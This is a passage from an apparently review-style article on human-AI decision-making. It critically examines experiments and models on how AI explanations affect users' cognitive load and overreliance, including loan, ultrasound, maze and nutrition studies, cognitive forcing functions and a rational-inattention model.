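Later experiments found much less change in load. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, report in full the loan experiment that CG3HCI summarised. They divided 288 people, most with little lending experience, into six groups. One group saw only the eleven facts in the application. Another also saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. The other four saw all of this plus one type of explanation: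 three similar applicants, a SHAP chart, a rule, or three counterfactuals.

All participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it. The AI was right about five of those eight. After each decision, they rated its difficulty from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult").

Cau and Spano report no overall effect of explanation type on load. The AI's confidence made the clearest difference. When it was high, people rated decisions as less difficult (3.3 on average, compared with 3.7 when it was low) and agreed with more of the predictions (84%, compared with 61%). Applications on which the AI was confident but wrong felt easier (about 3.4) than those on which it was unsure but right (about 3.8). People accepted 79% of the confident errors, so finding a decision easy did little to protect them from the AI's mistakes.

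It is less clear that the confidence score itself made the work easier. The researchers used different applications for high and low scores instead of varying the score on the same application. A model's score is likely to be low when the facts in an application support different decisions, and such an application would be harder for a person to judge even without seeing the score.

Only counterfactual explanations had a notable effect on cognitive load, and it appeared only in an analysis that the researchers added after testing their hypotheses. The reported drop in load for correct predictions is based on an interaction of −0.48 points, which means that the effect of counterfactuals on difficulty was 0.48 points lower for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Counterfactuals could have produced this gap by making correct predictions easier to handle or by making wrong ones harder.

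The accuracy results give some support to the second possibility. If wrong predictions are the reference category, as the wording of the results suggests, counterfactuals raised accuracy by 0.87 in log-odds when the AI was wrong, but by only 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. So counterfactuals may have helped mainly by getting people to reject the AI's errors, and any extra difficulty in those cases could have come from useful checking. This interpretation rests on an unplanned analysis of eight applications, and a new experiment would have to confirm it.

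The counterfactuals and the similar applicants looked almost the same on screen, but only the counterfactuals had a measurable effect on cognitive load. The amount of material shown therefore cannot fully explain how explanations affect load.

Cau and Spano also tested whether load depends on *need for cognition*, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys hard thinking. They measured it with six questions and split participants at the median. Among those who saw explanations, the high and low groups hardly differed in rated difficulty (a gap of 0.08 points, p = 0.47) or accuracy (p = 0.78). Both groups ranked the facts of the application as most important to their decision, then the explanation, then the information about the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

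This null result contrasts with an earlier nutrition experiment, in which Buçinca and colleagues found that people with a low need for cognition rated the task as more demanding. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less in a complex, unfamiliar task. The median split may also explain the difference, because it groups people who scored just above the median with those who scored highest, which makes a modest relationship harder to detect.

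In medicine, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, added explanations step by step. They asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. Everyone went through the same five stages in the same order, with ten images in each:

1. No AI.
2. The AI's diagnosis.
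3. The diagnosis and the probability of each possible result.
4. All of this, with the suspected location of the tumour.
5. All of this, with areas of high and low confidence marked around the location.

After each stage, the clinicians answered two questions from the NASA-TLX on five-point scales. Compared with the diagnosis alone, mental demand was 0.04 points lower with probabilities, 0.18 lower with the tumour's location and 0.11 lower with the marked areas. None of these differences was statistically significant. Rezaeian and colleagues say in their discussion that the most detailed explanation increased mental demand, but they estimated a slight decrease.

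Stress rose by 0.39 points when the clinicians first saw the tumour's location (p = 0.015). The increases at the other two stages were smaller and not significant. The 0.39-point rise is weak evidence because it is one of six comparisons and would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

The fixed order makes both findings hard to interpret. Clinicians could have become faster and more comfortable with practice, which would hide any load the explanations added. They could also have become tired or bored, which might explain the stress. With only 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

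What participants had to work with before seeing an explanation may account for part of the contrast with Herm's large effects. The clinicians in the comparison stage already had the AI's diagnosis and knew how to read a scan, while the medical students without an explanation were guessing. If an explanation reduces load mainly by showing people where to look or what to answer, it would save little for an expert who already has the answer on the screen.

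### Which features make an explanation demanding?

Researchers have also tried to predict load from the explanation itself, before anyone reads it. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, began this line of work with two kinds of model that people can read directly. A *linear model* gives each feature one weight, which a designer can show as a bar. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) gives each feature a curve and adds up the results:

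prediction = f₁(balance) + f₂(income) + f₃(age) + …

A curve can show, for instance, that an extra $1,000 matters a lot for an applicant with an empty account and hardly at all for one with $50,000. But with curves, an explanation with twelve features becomes a page of twelve graphs. The COGAM method compromises by keeping the most informative curves, turning others into bars and dropping the features that matter least.

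To choose among the possible compromises, the researchers needed a number for load. They drew on psychological research showing that people divide a line graph into *visual chunks*, the stretches between the points where the line changes direction. A curve with three turning points has four chunks. Their formula adds up the parts of the display:

load ∝ curve chunks + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

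The weights α and β account for the possibility that a straight line or a bar takes more or less work than a chunk of a curve. The researchers estimated these weights by timing 305 people as they memorised explanations. A bar added about two thirds as much to the logarithm of reading time as a straight line in its own graph (0.048 against 0.071), which supports combining simple relationships in one bar chart.

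The evidence on chunks is weaker. When the researchers entered curves and chunks into the calculation separately, each extra curve increased the logarithm of reading time by 0.385, but each extra chunk *reduced* it by 0.073. Because the two had risen almost in step in the materials, with about 0.293 curves per chunk, the researchers combined them:

0.385 × 0.293 − 0.073 ≈ 0.04

The combined figure is positive only because more chunks usually meant more graphs. The experiment therefore shows that extra graphs take time to read, but not that a graph with more bends takes longer than a smoother one. The full calculation, which also included age and how well people remembered the explanation, accounted for 34% of the variation in reading time.

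Abdul and colleagues then compared three explanations of a model that predicts house prices: bars only, curves only and a COGAM mixture. Only the 398 of 1,858 people who passed a graph-reading test took part. Those who saw curves only took the longest to study the explanation and remembered it least well. But the groups did not differ in reported mental effort, which averaged 5.8 out of 7. This may be because each person saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with, and because everyone found the task hard, which left little room for higher ratings.

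Kruschel and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each person many graphs. Their 57 participants ranked, compared and rated curves from a set of 144. The best predictor of the average effort rating was the number of *kinks*, meaning peaks and troughs:

effort rating = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

The formula predicts a rating of 3.9 out of 9 for a curve with 4 kinks and 7.1 for one with 50. Because of the logarithm, the first kink adds 0.95 points and the tenth only 0.13. Smoothing a curve from 50 kinks to 40 would therefore make little difference to the reader.

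The formula explained 86.4% of the variation between curves, which is high, but the ratings were averaged over at least 12 people. The graphs also had no real-world labels, and participants read values from them without making any decision. A loan officer assessing an application could ignore most of the kinks and look only at the part of the curve near the applicant's balance.

An explanation that is quick to read can still be hard to use. Abdul and colleagues asked participants how much the predicted price would change if one feature went from one value to another. Participants who saw only bars had read their explanation faster than those who saw only curves, but their answers were the least accurate. Participants could read two values off a curve and compare them, but with a bar they had to multiply. One participant complained of having to do "a large portion of the math". Cognitive fit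 theory predicts this result, although the researchers measured accuracy on these questions, not cognitive load.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) interviewed 24 students to compare how people reason with decision trees, which lead the reader through a series of if-then rules, and with tables of weights. Students given weights often did not calculate, and just noted which features were high and whether each one counted for or against the result. Others multiplied and added roughly. With decision trees, students followed the branches one threshold at a time.

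The researchers built these strategies into CoXAM, a computer simulation of a person using an explanation. The simulated reader picks the strategy with the highest value:

value = chance of a correct answer − γ × expected time

Here γ is how much the reader minds each extra second. Suppose following a rule gives a 70% chance of success in 9 seconds, while judging from the weights gives 73% in 11 seconds. With γ = 0.01, the weights score higher, at 0.62 against 0.61. With γ = 0.02, a reader in more of a hurry prefers the rule, at 0.52 against 0.51. A small difference in reading time can therefore change which explanation people use, even when the slower one would give better answers.

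CoXAM also models memory, so items are easier to recall if the reader has used them often or recently. Forgetting affects rules more than weights because the reader has to remember each feature, its threshold and which branch comes next. If a path through the tree involves six items and the reader has a 90% chance of recalling each one, the chance of recalling all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A reader who forgets one of six weights can still make a reasonable guess from the other five.

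To test this, the researchers asked 340 people to predict an AI's decisions about wines or mushrooms, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. When the rules were not visible, accuracy in the groups that had learned rules fell from 79% to 64% with mushrooms and from 75% to 64% with wines. The groups that had learned weights showed no significant drop.

The better format also depended on the data. When people worked from memory, weights led to more accurate predictions than rules about wine (72% against 64%), where the relationships were close to linear. When people could see the explanation, rules led to more accurate predictions about mushrooms (79% against 66%), where the relationships were less regular.

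Larger explanations, with six weights instead of three or a third level added to the tree, had no significant effect on accuracy. They may still have been harder to process. CoXAM infers cognitive load from estimated reasoning times, and the researchers did not measure it in the participants, who may have coped with the extra detail by ignoring it. The simulation's accuracy correlated closely with that of real participants (r = 0.91), but the researchers had first fitted the simulation to those same people's answers.

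The number of graphs in an explanation is a reasonable guide to how long it takes to read, and the number of kinks in a curve is a reasonable guide to how demanding it looks. Neither is a good guide to the cognitive load of making a decision with the explanation. That load seems to depend more on whether the explanation answers the reader's question without further calculation, and on whether it stays on the screen. Covering a single case may also help, since Herm's two least effortful explanations were both local, but the local counterfactual took as much effort as the global explanation. This ranking of features is partly inferred from accuracy and reading time, because few experimenters have changed one feature at a time and measured load directly. Maze experiments with easier and harder versions of an explanation come closer to that design, and they also test how the extra effort affects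 reliance.

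## Why would mental effort lead people to accept AI predictions?

Most people avoid mental effort when they can. Louise David and colleagues analysed more than 100 studies and found this preference across a wide range of tasks and participants, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM. Accepting an AI prediction takes almost no effort, so a loan officer, for example, can easily avoid work by accepting it. But people don't accept every prediction, and researchers have offered two explanations for why they accept some and not others. One is that people rely on quick judgement unless something makes them think. The other is that they weigh the effort of checking a prediction against what they would gain by checking.

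### Quick judgement

Dual-process theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pioneered, divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic and works by rules of thumb. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people use it less because it takes more effort. Relying on System 1 usually works well. An experienced officer who uses it to recognise a familiar kind of file, for example, is probably right.

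Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general rule about when to follow an AI system, and take an explanation as a sign of competence instead of assessing its content. Problems start when people's rule is that the AI is usually right.

Some early evidence came from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which compared two ways to test explanations. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained each judgement with either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In a *proxy task*, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, so they needed to study the explanation. In the real task, another 102 people judged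 the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw explanations they could ignore.

In the proxy task, people found the ingredient lists slightly more demanding than the similar meals (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale), and 62% preferred the similar meals. In the real task, 63% preferred the lists, even though people answered correctly less often with them when the AI was wrong (48% of the time, against 63% with similar meals). The question had only two possible answers, so people accepted 52% of the AI's errors with lists and 37% with similar meals.

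The researchers suspect that people found the lists too demanding and accepted the AI's answer to avoid examining them. This is a guess, because they report no ratings of mental demand for the real task. Alternatively, the errors may have been easier to see in the photographs. In a small follow-up study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and many said that the similar meals made errors easier to identify. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers concluded that talking through a decision may itself make people think harder about the explanation.

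### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In their 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried three versions in AI-assisted decisions:

- *On demand*: the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- *Update*: the person answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
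- *Wait*: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement for it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI. The table shows the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove.

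| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated difficulty (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003). But on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI, and accuracy across all meals hardly changed. The averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right, so some of the improvement seems to have come from people rejecting more advice, both good and bad. For the complete decision, which also included choosing the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, and the difference was not significant.

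The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues shows that forcing functions changed people's behaviour, but not that they did so by making people think harder. Participants did not report a harder task with forcing functions, although they might be expected to if they were thinking harder. However, they were asked about difficulty, not effort. People who rated the task as more difficult also caught more of the AI's errors, which would make sense if some of the difficulty came from checking.

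The researchers also concluded that forcing functions mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, the trait of enjoying hard thinking, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, complete decisions improved significantly only in the high group (from 2% to 11% correct, compared with 3% to 6% in the low group). But both groups improved by similar amounts in choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

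More recently, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied forcing functions to AI-assisted writing. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, the AI produced a plan and a draft based on it, and the researchers had put an error in three of the five plans. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

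Cognitive load, measured as the average of five of the six NASA-TLX questions, did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39). The researchers conclude that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". The evidence for this is weak. People who did the assumptions exercise accepted significantly fewer errors than those who did the what-if exercise, but no group differed significantly from the control group. With only 45 to 60 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest increase in cognitive load.

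The accuracy results are harder to interpret because the raw figures and the regression disagree. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures, but the least accurate in a regression that adjusted for the task and for personal traits, at 33% compared with 52% in the control group. The regression also reversed the order of the tasks, with higher accuracy on the plans that contained errors. One possible reason is that the researchers accidentally coded the regression to predict mistakes instead of correct answers, but the paper does not discuss this.

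### Weighing the effort of checking

Dual-process theory does less to explain why people sometimes check an AI's answer when nobody makes them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people choose, often unconsciously, between doing the task alone, verifying the AI's answer and accepting it without checking. In their account, people choose the option that seems to best balance benefits, such as a better chance of being right, against drawbacks, such as effort and time.

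On this view, explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because reading them takes about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone who gets help with a reading-comprehension question in the form of a long written argument now has two texts to read. An explanation should help only when it makes verification cheap enough to be worth doing. Vasconcelos and colleagues derive five predictions:

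1. As tasks become harder, explanations reduce overreliance more, compared with showing only the AI's prediction.
2. As an explanation becomes easier to understand, overreliance falls.
3. As the payment for a correct answer rises, overreliance falls.
4. As tasks become harder, people value explanations more.
5. As an explanation becomes easier to understand, people value the AI more.

They state the framework in words, but a simple formula captures the idea:

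value = chance of a correct answer × reward − effort

Suppose a person earns 100 points for finding the correct exit from a maze. An AI that is right 80% of the time suggests an exit and may also show its route, either as a highlighted path or as written directions. The chances and efforts in this table are invented.

| Option | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 0.80 × 100 − 0 = 80 | 0.80 × 100 − 0 = 80 |
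| Solve the maze alone | 0.99 × 100 − 5 = 94 | 0.90 × 100 − 30 = 60 |
| Check a highlighted path | 0.99 × 100 − 4 = 95 | 0.95 × 100 − 8 = 87 |
| Check written directions | 0.99 × 100 − 10 = 89 | 0.95 × 100 − 25 = 70 |

In the easy maze, the person will find the exit without help, so the highlighted path adds only 1 point to the value of the best option. In the hard maze, a person without an explanation accepts the AI's answer even when it is wrong. The highlighted path adds 7 points there because it makes checking the answer better than accepting it. The written directions add nothing, because accepting the answer is still better than checking them.

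A larger reward can also change the choice. If a correct answer in the hard maze earns 400 points, accepting is worth 320, solving the maze alone 330 and checking the written directions 355. More generally, checking is better than accepting when:

effort of checking < (chance of being right after checking − chance that the AI is right) × reward

In the hard maze, with a reward of 100 points, this limit is (0.95 − 0.80) × 100 = 15 points of effort. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the limit would be zero and the person would accept every answer, including the few wrong ones. The theory of rational inattention models this kind of trade-off mathematically.

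### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their predictions in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to choose the correct exit from four options in a maze. Easy mazes were 10 × 10 squares, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right for 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot tests. When the AI was wrong, its path to the exit went through a wall.

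Participants first practised with feedback, then worked without it. To limit the influence of trust, the researchers never told them how accurate the AI was. In the first study, people with easy and medium mazes did 30 test mazes, and the AI's suggestion was wrong in six of them. The hard mazes took longer, so a separate group did 15 of them, and each person's overreliance score came from only three wrong suggestions.

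The estimates for overreliance have no stated units, but given their size, they are probably in log-odds. On this scale, a difference of −1.74 divides the odds of accepting a wrong answer by e^1.74, or about 5.7. If people accepted half of the wrong answers before, they would now accept about 15%. The intervals in the table are 95% credible intervals, so under the statistical model, each has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

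| Study | Comparison | Difference (95% interval) | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (340 people) | No explanation: medium minus easy mazes | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | Yes |
| 1 | Easy mazes: highlighted path minus no explanation | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) | Yes (no difference) |
| 1 | Medium mazes: the same comparison | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) | No |
| 1 | Hard mazes: the same comparison | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) | Yes |
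| 1 | Hard mazes: effect of need for cognition on the benefit of explanations | 0.35 (−0.76 to 1.49) | No |
| 2 (170 new, 170 from Study 1) | Medium mazes: highlighted path minus written directions | −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) | Yes |
| 2 | Hard mazes: the same comparison | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) | Yes |
| 3 (31 new, 255 from Studies 1 and 2) | Hard mazes: path that stops at the wall minus no explanation | −3.34 (−5.36 to −1.31) | No formal prediction |
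| 3 | Hard mazes: path that turns blue after the wall minus no explanation | −41.70 (−153.76 to −5.06) | No formal prediction |
| 4 (114 people) | Hard mazes: bonus of 50 cents minus bonus of 1 cent | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) | Yes |
| 4 | Hard mazes: highlighted path minus no explanation | −2.47 (−3.36 to −1.72) | Yes |
| 5 (76 people) | Value of highlighted paths: medium minus easy mazes | 17.0 credits (5.2 to 28.7) | Yes |
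| 5 | Medium mazes: value of highlighted paths minus written directions | 18.6 credits (9.5 to 27.8) | Yes |

The best-supported result is that highlighted paths reduced overreliance in hard mazes. The researchers found this in Study 1 and again with new participants in Study 4. It is an exception to the many experiments in which explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. In an unplanned analysis, highlighted paths also made people more accurate in the hard mazes.

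The first prediction has less support than the table may suggest. The estimated benefit of an explanation grows with the size of the maze, from 0.16 to 0.92 to 1.74, as the framework predicts. But the prediction is about the difference between these benefits, which the researchers did not test directly. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a difference of about 1.6 between hard and easy mazes, with an interval from −0.6 to 3.7. The easy-maze result also does not rule out an effect of explanations, because its interval includes reductions larger than the one estimated for hard mazes.

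Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough for explanations to help. They also suggest that the hard mazes were so demanding that even people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, were likely to accept the AI's answer. In an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes, however, the benefit of explanations was smaller among people who scored higher on this trait. This could mean that people who enjoy thinking check the AI's answer anyway, but a new study would need to test this.

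Study 2 supports the idea that an explanation has to be easy to check to reduce overreliance. Written directions such as "left, left, up" gave the same route as the highlighted path, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more of the AI's wrong answers with the directions than with the highlighted path. In a further unplanned analysis, written directions led to about as much overreliance as no explanation for every size of maze. This counts against the idea that any explanation makes an AI look competent, at least for these mazes.

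In Study 3, the researchers tried to make errors impossible to miss by turning the path blue after it went through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. This 0% rate comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. Even if nearly one person in five would sometimes accept such an error, a group of 15 could plausibly include none of them. The zero also explains the extreme estimate of −41.70, since log-odds have no lower limit when a group makes no errors. The design would be hard to use elsewhere because software that can detect where the AI's path breaks the rules could reject the answer instead of colouring the path blue.

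The bonus in Study 4 reduced overreliance, as the framework predicts. Dual-process theory can also explain this result, because a reward may motivate people to use System 2. The two accounts are therefore less opposed than they appear, since the framework describes when people switch between the two ways of thinking that dual-process theory describes.

Study 5 used a method called *cognitive effort discounting* to measure how much people would give up to avoid effort. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each of five choices. The number of credits a person would give up for the explanation measured how much they valued it.

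The rule for changing the offer, as printed in the paper, has a flaw. The offer should keep falling for someone who always chose the explanation, but that person would see offers of 50, 25, 37.5, 31.25 and 34.4 credits, and would end at 32.8. The method would therefore underestimate the value of an explanation to the people who wanted it most. The results still support the predicted order, with explanations worth more in medium mazes than in easy ones and highlighted paths worth more than written directions. The amounts were small, since 18.6 credits in a medium maze were worth less than two cents.

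### When can an explanation expose an error?

In these mazes, a path through a wall always meant the AI's answer was wrong. An officer reading a feature-attribution chart has no such test, because the chart can describe the model accurately even when the prediction is wrong. A chart may occasionally expose a mistake about the applicant, but most of the model's errors probably come from facts missing from the file or events nobody could foresee.

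Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve joint decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. They compare mazes to NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are probably slow to find but quick to check. Finding a route through a large maze may mean trying many dead ends, but checking a route only means following it. However, they note that an illegal path to one exit doesn't prove that no legal path leads there. Vasconcelos and colleagues removed this uncertainty by showing illegal paths only with wrong answers.

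Fok and Weld apply their argument to 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judge that explanations let people verify the AI's answer in only five, including the mazes. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true of three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three tasks people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining 21 showed no such gain, including one from a study of lending with feature-importance explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified tasks whose results were already known. Having people unaware of the results classify the tasks would be a stricter test.

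The formula above shows why an easier chart may not help the officer. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and studying the chart raises the officer's chance of a correct decision to 81%. If a correct decision earns 100 points, checking is worth at most 1 point of effort. Making the chart twice as easy to read would hardly matter, because the officer gains so little from reading it. An explanation therefore has to help people detect errors as well as be easy to check. The maze studies mainly varied the effort needed to check, using explanations that always contained enough information to expose an error.

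Accepting the prediction without reading the chart may then be reasonable, even though some accepted predictions will be wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention clinicians who had no time for feature-based explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. They also acknowledge that methods such as SHAP may give users only a rough understanding of an AI's output and don't necessarily show whether a prediction is right.

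Some explanations make a prediction easier to verify than others do, as Fok and Weld say, and this may be true of loan explanations. For example, a loan officer who finds the counterfactual's $14,000 threshold absurd has a reason to doubt the prediction. This may be why counterfactuals seemed to help people reject wrong predictions in Cau and Spano's unplanned analysis.

### Could the framework be wrong?

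A cost-benefit framework can become circular. Researchers could conclude that checking took too much effort whenever people accept a wrong answer, and little enough effort whenever they reject one, so that no result would count against the framework. The maze studies largely avoid this because the researchers set the size of the maze, the format of the explanation and the bonus before they observed anyone's reliance. The framework's prediction for medium mazes failed, which shows that it can be wrong. But when the researchers respond that the medium mazes were not hard enough, they are inferring the effort of checking from the result.

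They interpret earlier experiments in a similar way. They suggest that explanations did not reduce overreliance in one experiment because one task was too easy and the explanations for a harder task were too complicated. They also explain in one passage that forcing functions work by making the task more difficult, and in another that they work by making it take more effort to rely on the AI. Either could be true, but nobody can tell which without measuring effort.

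The framework also changed as the evidence came in. Before the maze studies, the team preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard version. The explanation highlighted the answer in the text. There appeared to be no large effect, so the researchers stopped well short of the planned number of participants and did not report the figures. They later concluded that five paragraphs were too easy to skim. They also revised their hypothesis. They had expected explanations to make an easy task more effortful, but now predicted only that explanations would not make it less effortful. The researchers deserve credit for reporting this openly, and studies that stop early are weak evidence either way. Still, they chose both the mazes and the final hypothesis after a first attempt had failed.

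*When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the first maze study, had as its main hypothesis that making a task more effortful would reduce overreliance when people have explanations. Taken literally, this is contradicted by the study's own estimates, which imply that overreliance with highlighted paths rose by about 3.2 log-odds between easy and medium mazes. The 2023 version makes the more defensible claim that the benefit of explanations over no explanation is greater in harder tasks. The earlier paper also states in a figure caption that explanations reduced overreliance in medium mazes, although its analysis did not support this.

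A stronger test would first measure how much effort checking takes. One group of people could check explanations for many different tasks while researchers recorded how long this took and how many errors they caught. Researchers would then test whether the framework could be used to predict how often a second group, free to accept the AI's answers or check them, accepted wrong ones. Study 5 partly followed this approach by measuring the value of explanations separately from reliance. But it compared only a few conditions and did not test whether people who valued explanations more also accepted fewer errors.

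The maze result appears to have been directly replicated only by the same team, in Study 4. The closest later experiment fits that result less well. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

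This fits cognitive forcing, since people have to work out the missing part themselves. It is harder to reconcile with the second of the five predictions, because a partial explanation should take more effort to check than a complete one. The cost-benefit framework could still be right if people found partial explanations quicker to check, or if working out the missing part made errors easier to notice. Researchers would have to measure checking time and error detection separately to find out.

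## What does a mathematical model of limited attention predict?

*Rational inattention*, a theory that goes back to the economist Christopher Sims, treats the amount of thinking as a choice. In the cost-benefit framework, a person either checks or doesn't, and in the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person either solves the task with a fixed amount of effort or accepts the AI's answer. Under rational inattention, a loan officer can also study one file a little harder than the next. The officer has all the facts at hand, but studying them takes attention, so the officer stops when more study would take more effort than the improvement in the decision is worth.

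In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tamer Boyacı, Caner Canyakmaz and Francis de Véricourt apply rational inattention to AI explanations. Their earlier model, in *Human and Machine* (2024), had no explanations, and its AI gave accurate but sometimes incomplete information. In that model, the AI never reduced overall accuracy, but it could lead people to think harder, especially when they had little attention to spare.

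### Uncertainty and the price of attention

The theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*. If the officer believes that an applicant will repay with probability p, the entropy is:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 0.693, when p is 0.5 and the officer has no idea. It is 0.325 when p is 0.9 and zero when the officer is certain. Studying the file lowers entropy on average, and the model charges for the reduction:

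cost = λ × (entropy before studying − average entropy afterwards)

A correct decision is worth 1, and the cost is in the same units. The model has four quantities:

- **μ** is the officer's belief that the applicant will repay, before seeing the prediction or studying the file.
- **θ** is the officer's belief that the AI is good. A good AI is always right and a bad one is no better than a coin toss, so the AI is right with probability θ + (1 − θ)/2.
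- **ξ** is how well the explanation reveals which kind of AI it is. A good AI gives a reassuring explanation with probability ξ and a worrying one otherwise. For a bad AI, these probabilities are reversed. At ξ = 0.5 the explanation is pure noise, which amounts to having none, and at ξ = 1 it always reveals the AI's quality.
- **λ** is the price of attention compared with the value of a correct decision. Time pressure and complex tasks raise it, and higher stakes lower it.

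In this model, the officer takes in the prediction and the explanation without effort, updates their belief, and then chooses how much to study the file. The mental burden of studying the file is therefore closer to cognitive effort than to cognitive load.

### How the officer's belief changes

Suppose the AI predicts "will repay" and the explanation is reassuring. There are three ways this can happen:

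1. The AI is good and the applicant will repay: ξμθ.
2. The AI is bad, and by luck the applicant will repay: ½(1 − ξ)(1 − θ)μ.
3. The AI is bad and the applicant will not repay: ½(1 − ξ)(1 − θ)(1 − μ).

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, divides the cases in which the applicant repays by all three:

new belief = [ξμθ + ½(1 − ξ)(1 − θ)μ] / [ξμθ + ½(1 − ξ)(1 − θ)]

If the AI predicts "will not repay" with a reassuring explanation, the applicant can repay only if the AI is bad:

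new belief = ½(1 − ξ)(1 − θ)μ / [ξ(1 − μ)θ + ½(1 − ξ)(1 − θ)]

For a worrying explanation, the same formulas apply with ξ and 1 − ξ swapped. With μ = 0.6, θ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.9, they give:

| Prediction | Explanation | How often | New belief that the applicant will repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will repay | Reassuring | 29.5% | 0.966 |
| Will repay | Worrying | 25.5% | 0.647 |
| Will not repay | Reassuring | 20.5% | 0.073 |
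| Will not repay | Worrying | 24.5% | 0.551 |

Without an explanation, the officer's belief would be 0.818 after "will repay" and 0.333 after "will not repay". A reassuring explanation moves the belief further towards the prediction, while a worrying one moves it back towards their initial 0.6.

### When the officer stops thinking

Suppose the officer studies the file until they are sure of one answer or the other with probability q. They will then be right with probability q. If their belief before studying was m, the value of the decision minus the cost of attention is:

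q − λ[H(m) − H(q)]

Becoming slightly surer adds to accuracy at a rate of 1 and to cost at a rate of λ ln(q/(1 − q)). The officer does best by stopping where the two rates are equal:

λ ln(q/(1 − q)) = 1, so q = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

The upper threshold for the officer's belief that the applicant will repay is q. Correct approvals and correct refusals are worth the same, so the lower threshold is 1 − q, or 1/(e^(1/λ) + 1). With λ = 0.4 the thresholds are 0.924 and 0.076. With λ = 1 they are 0.731 and 0.269, because an officer settles for less certainty when attention takes more effort. An officer whose belief is already above the upper threshold or below the lower one does not study the file.

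The starting belief m does not appear in the formula for q. A helpful prediction therefore starts the officer closer to the level of certainty at which they stop, but it does not change that level.

The main theorems cover only cases in which the officer would still study the file after either prediction from an unexplained AI. Boyacı and colleagues call the person and the AI complementary in these cases. The officer must be more accurate alone than the AI is, because otherwise at least one of the AI's predictions would carry them past a threshold. The theorems therefore leave out the many settings in which the AI is more accurate.

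### What happens as explanations improve

A weak explanation leaves all four beliefs between the thresholds. The officer studies every file up to the same certainty q, so accuracy, overreliance and underreliance are the same as with no explanation. The only change is that the officer needs less effort, because the explanation has already reduced some of the uncertainty.

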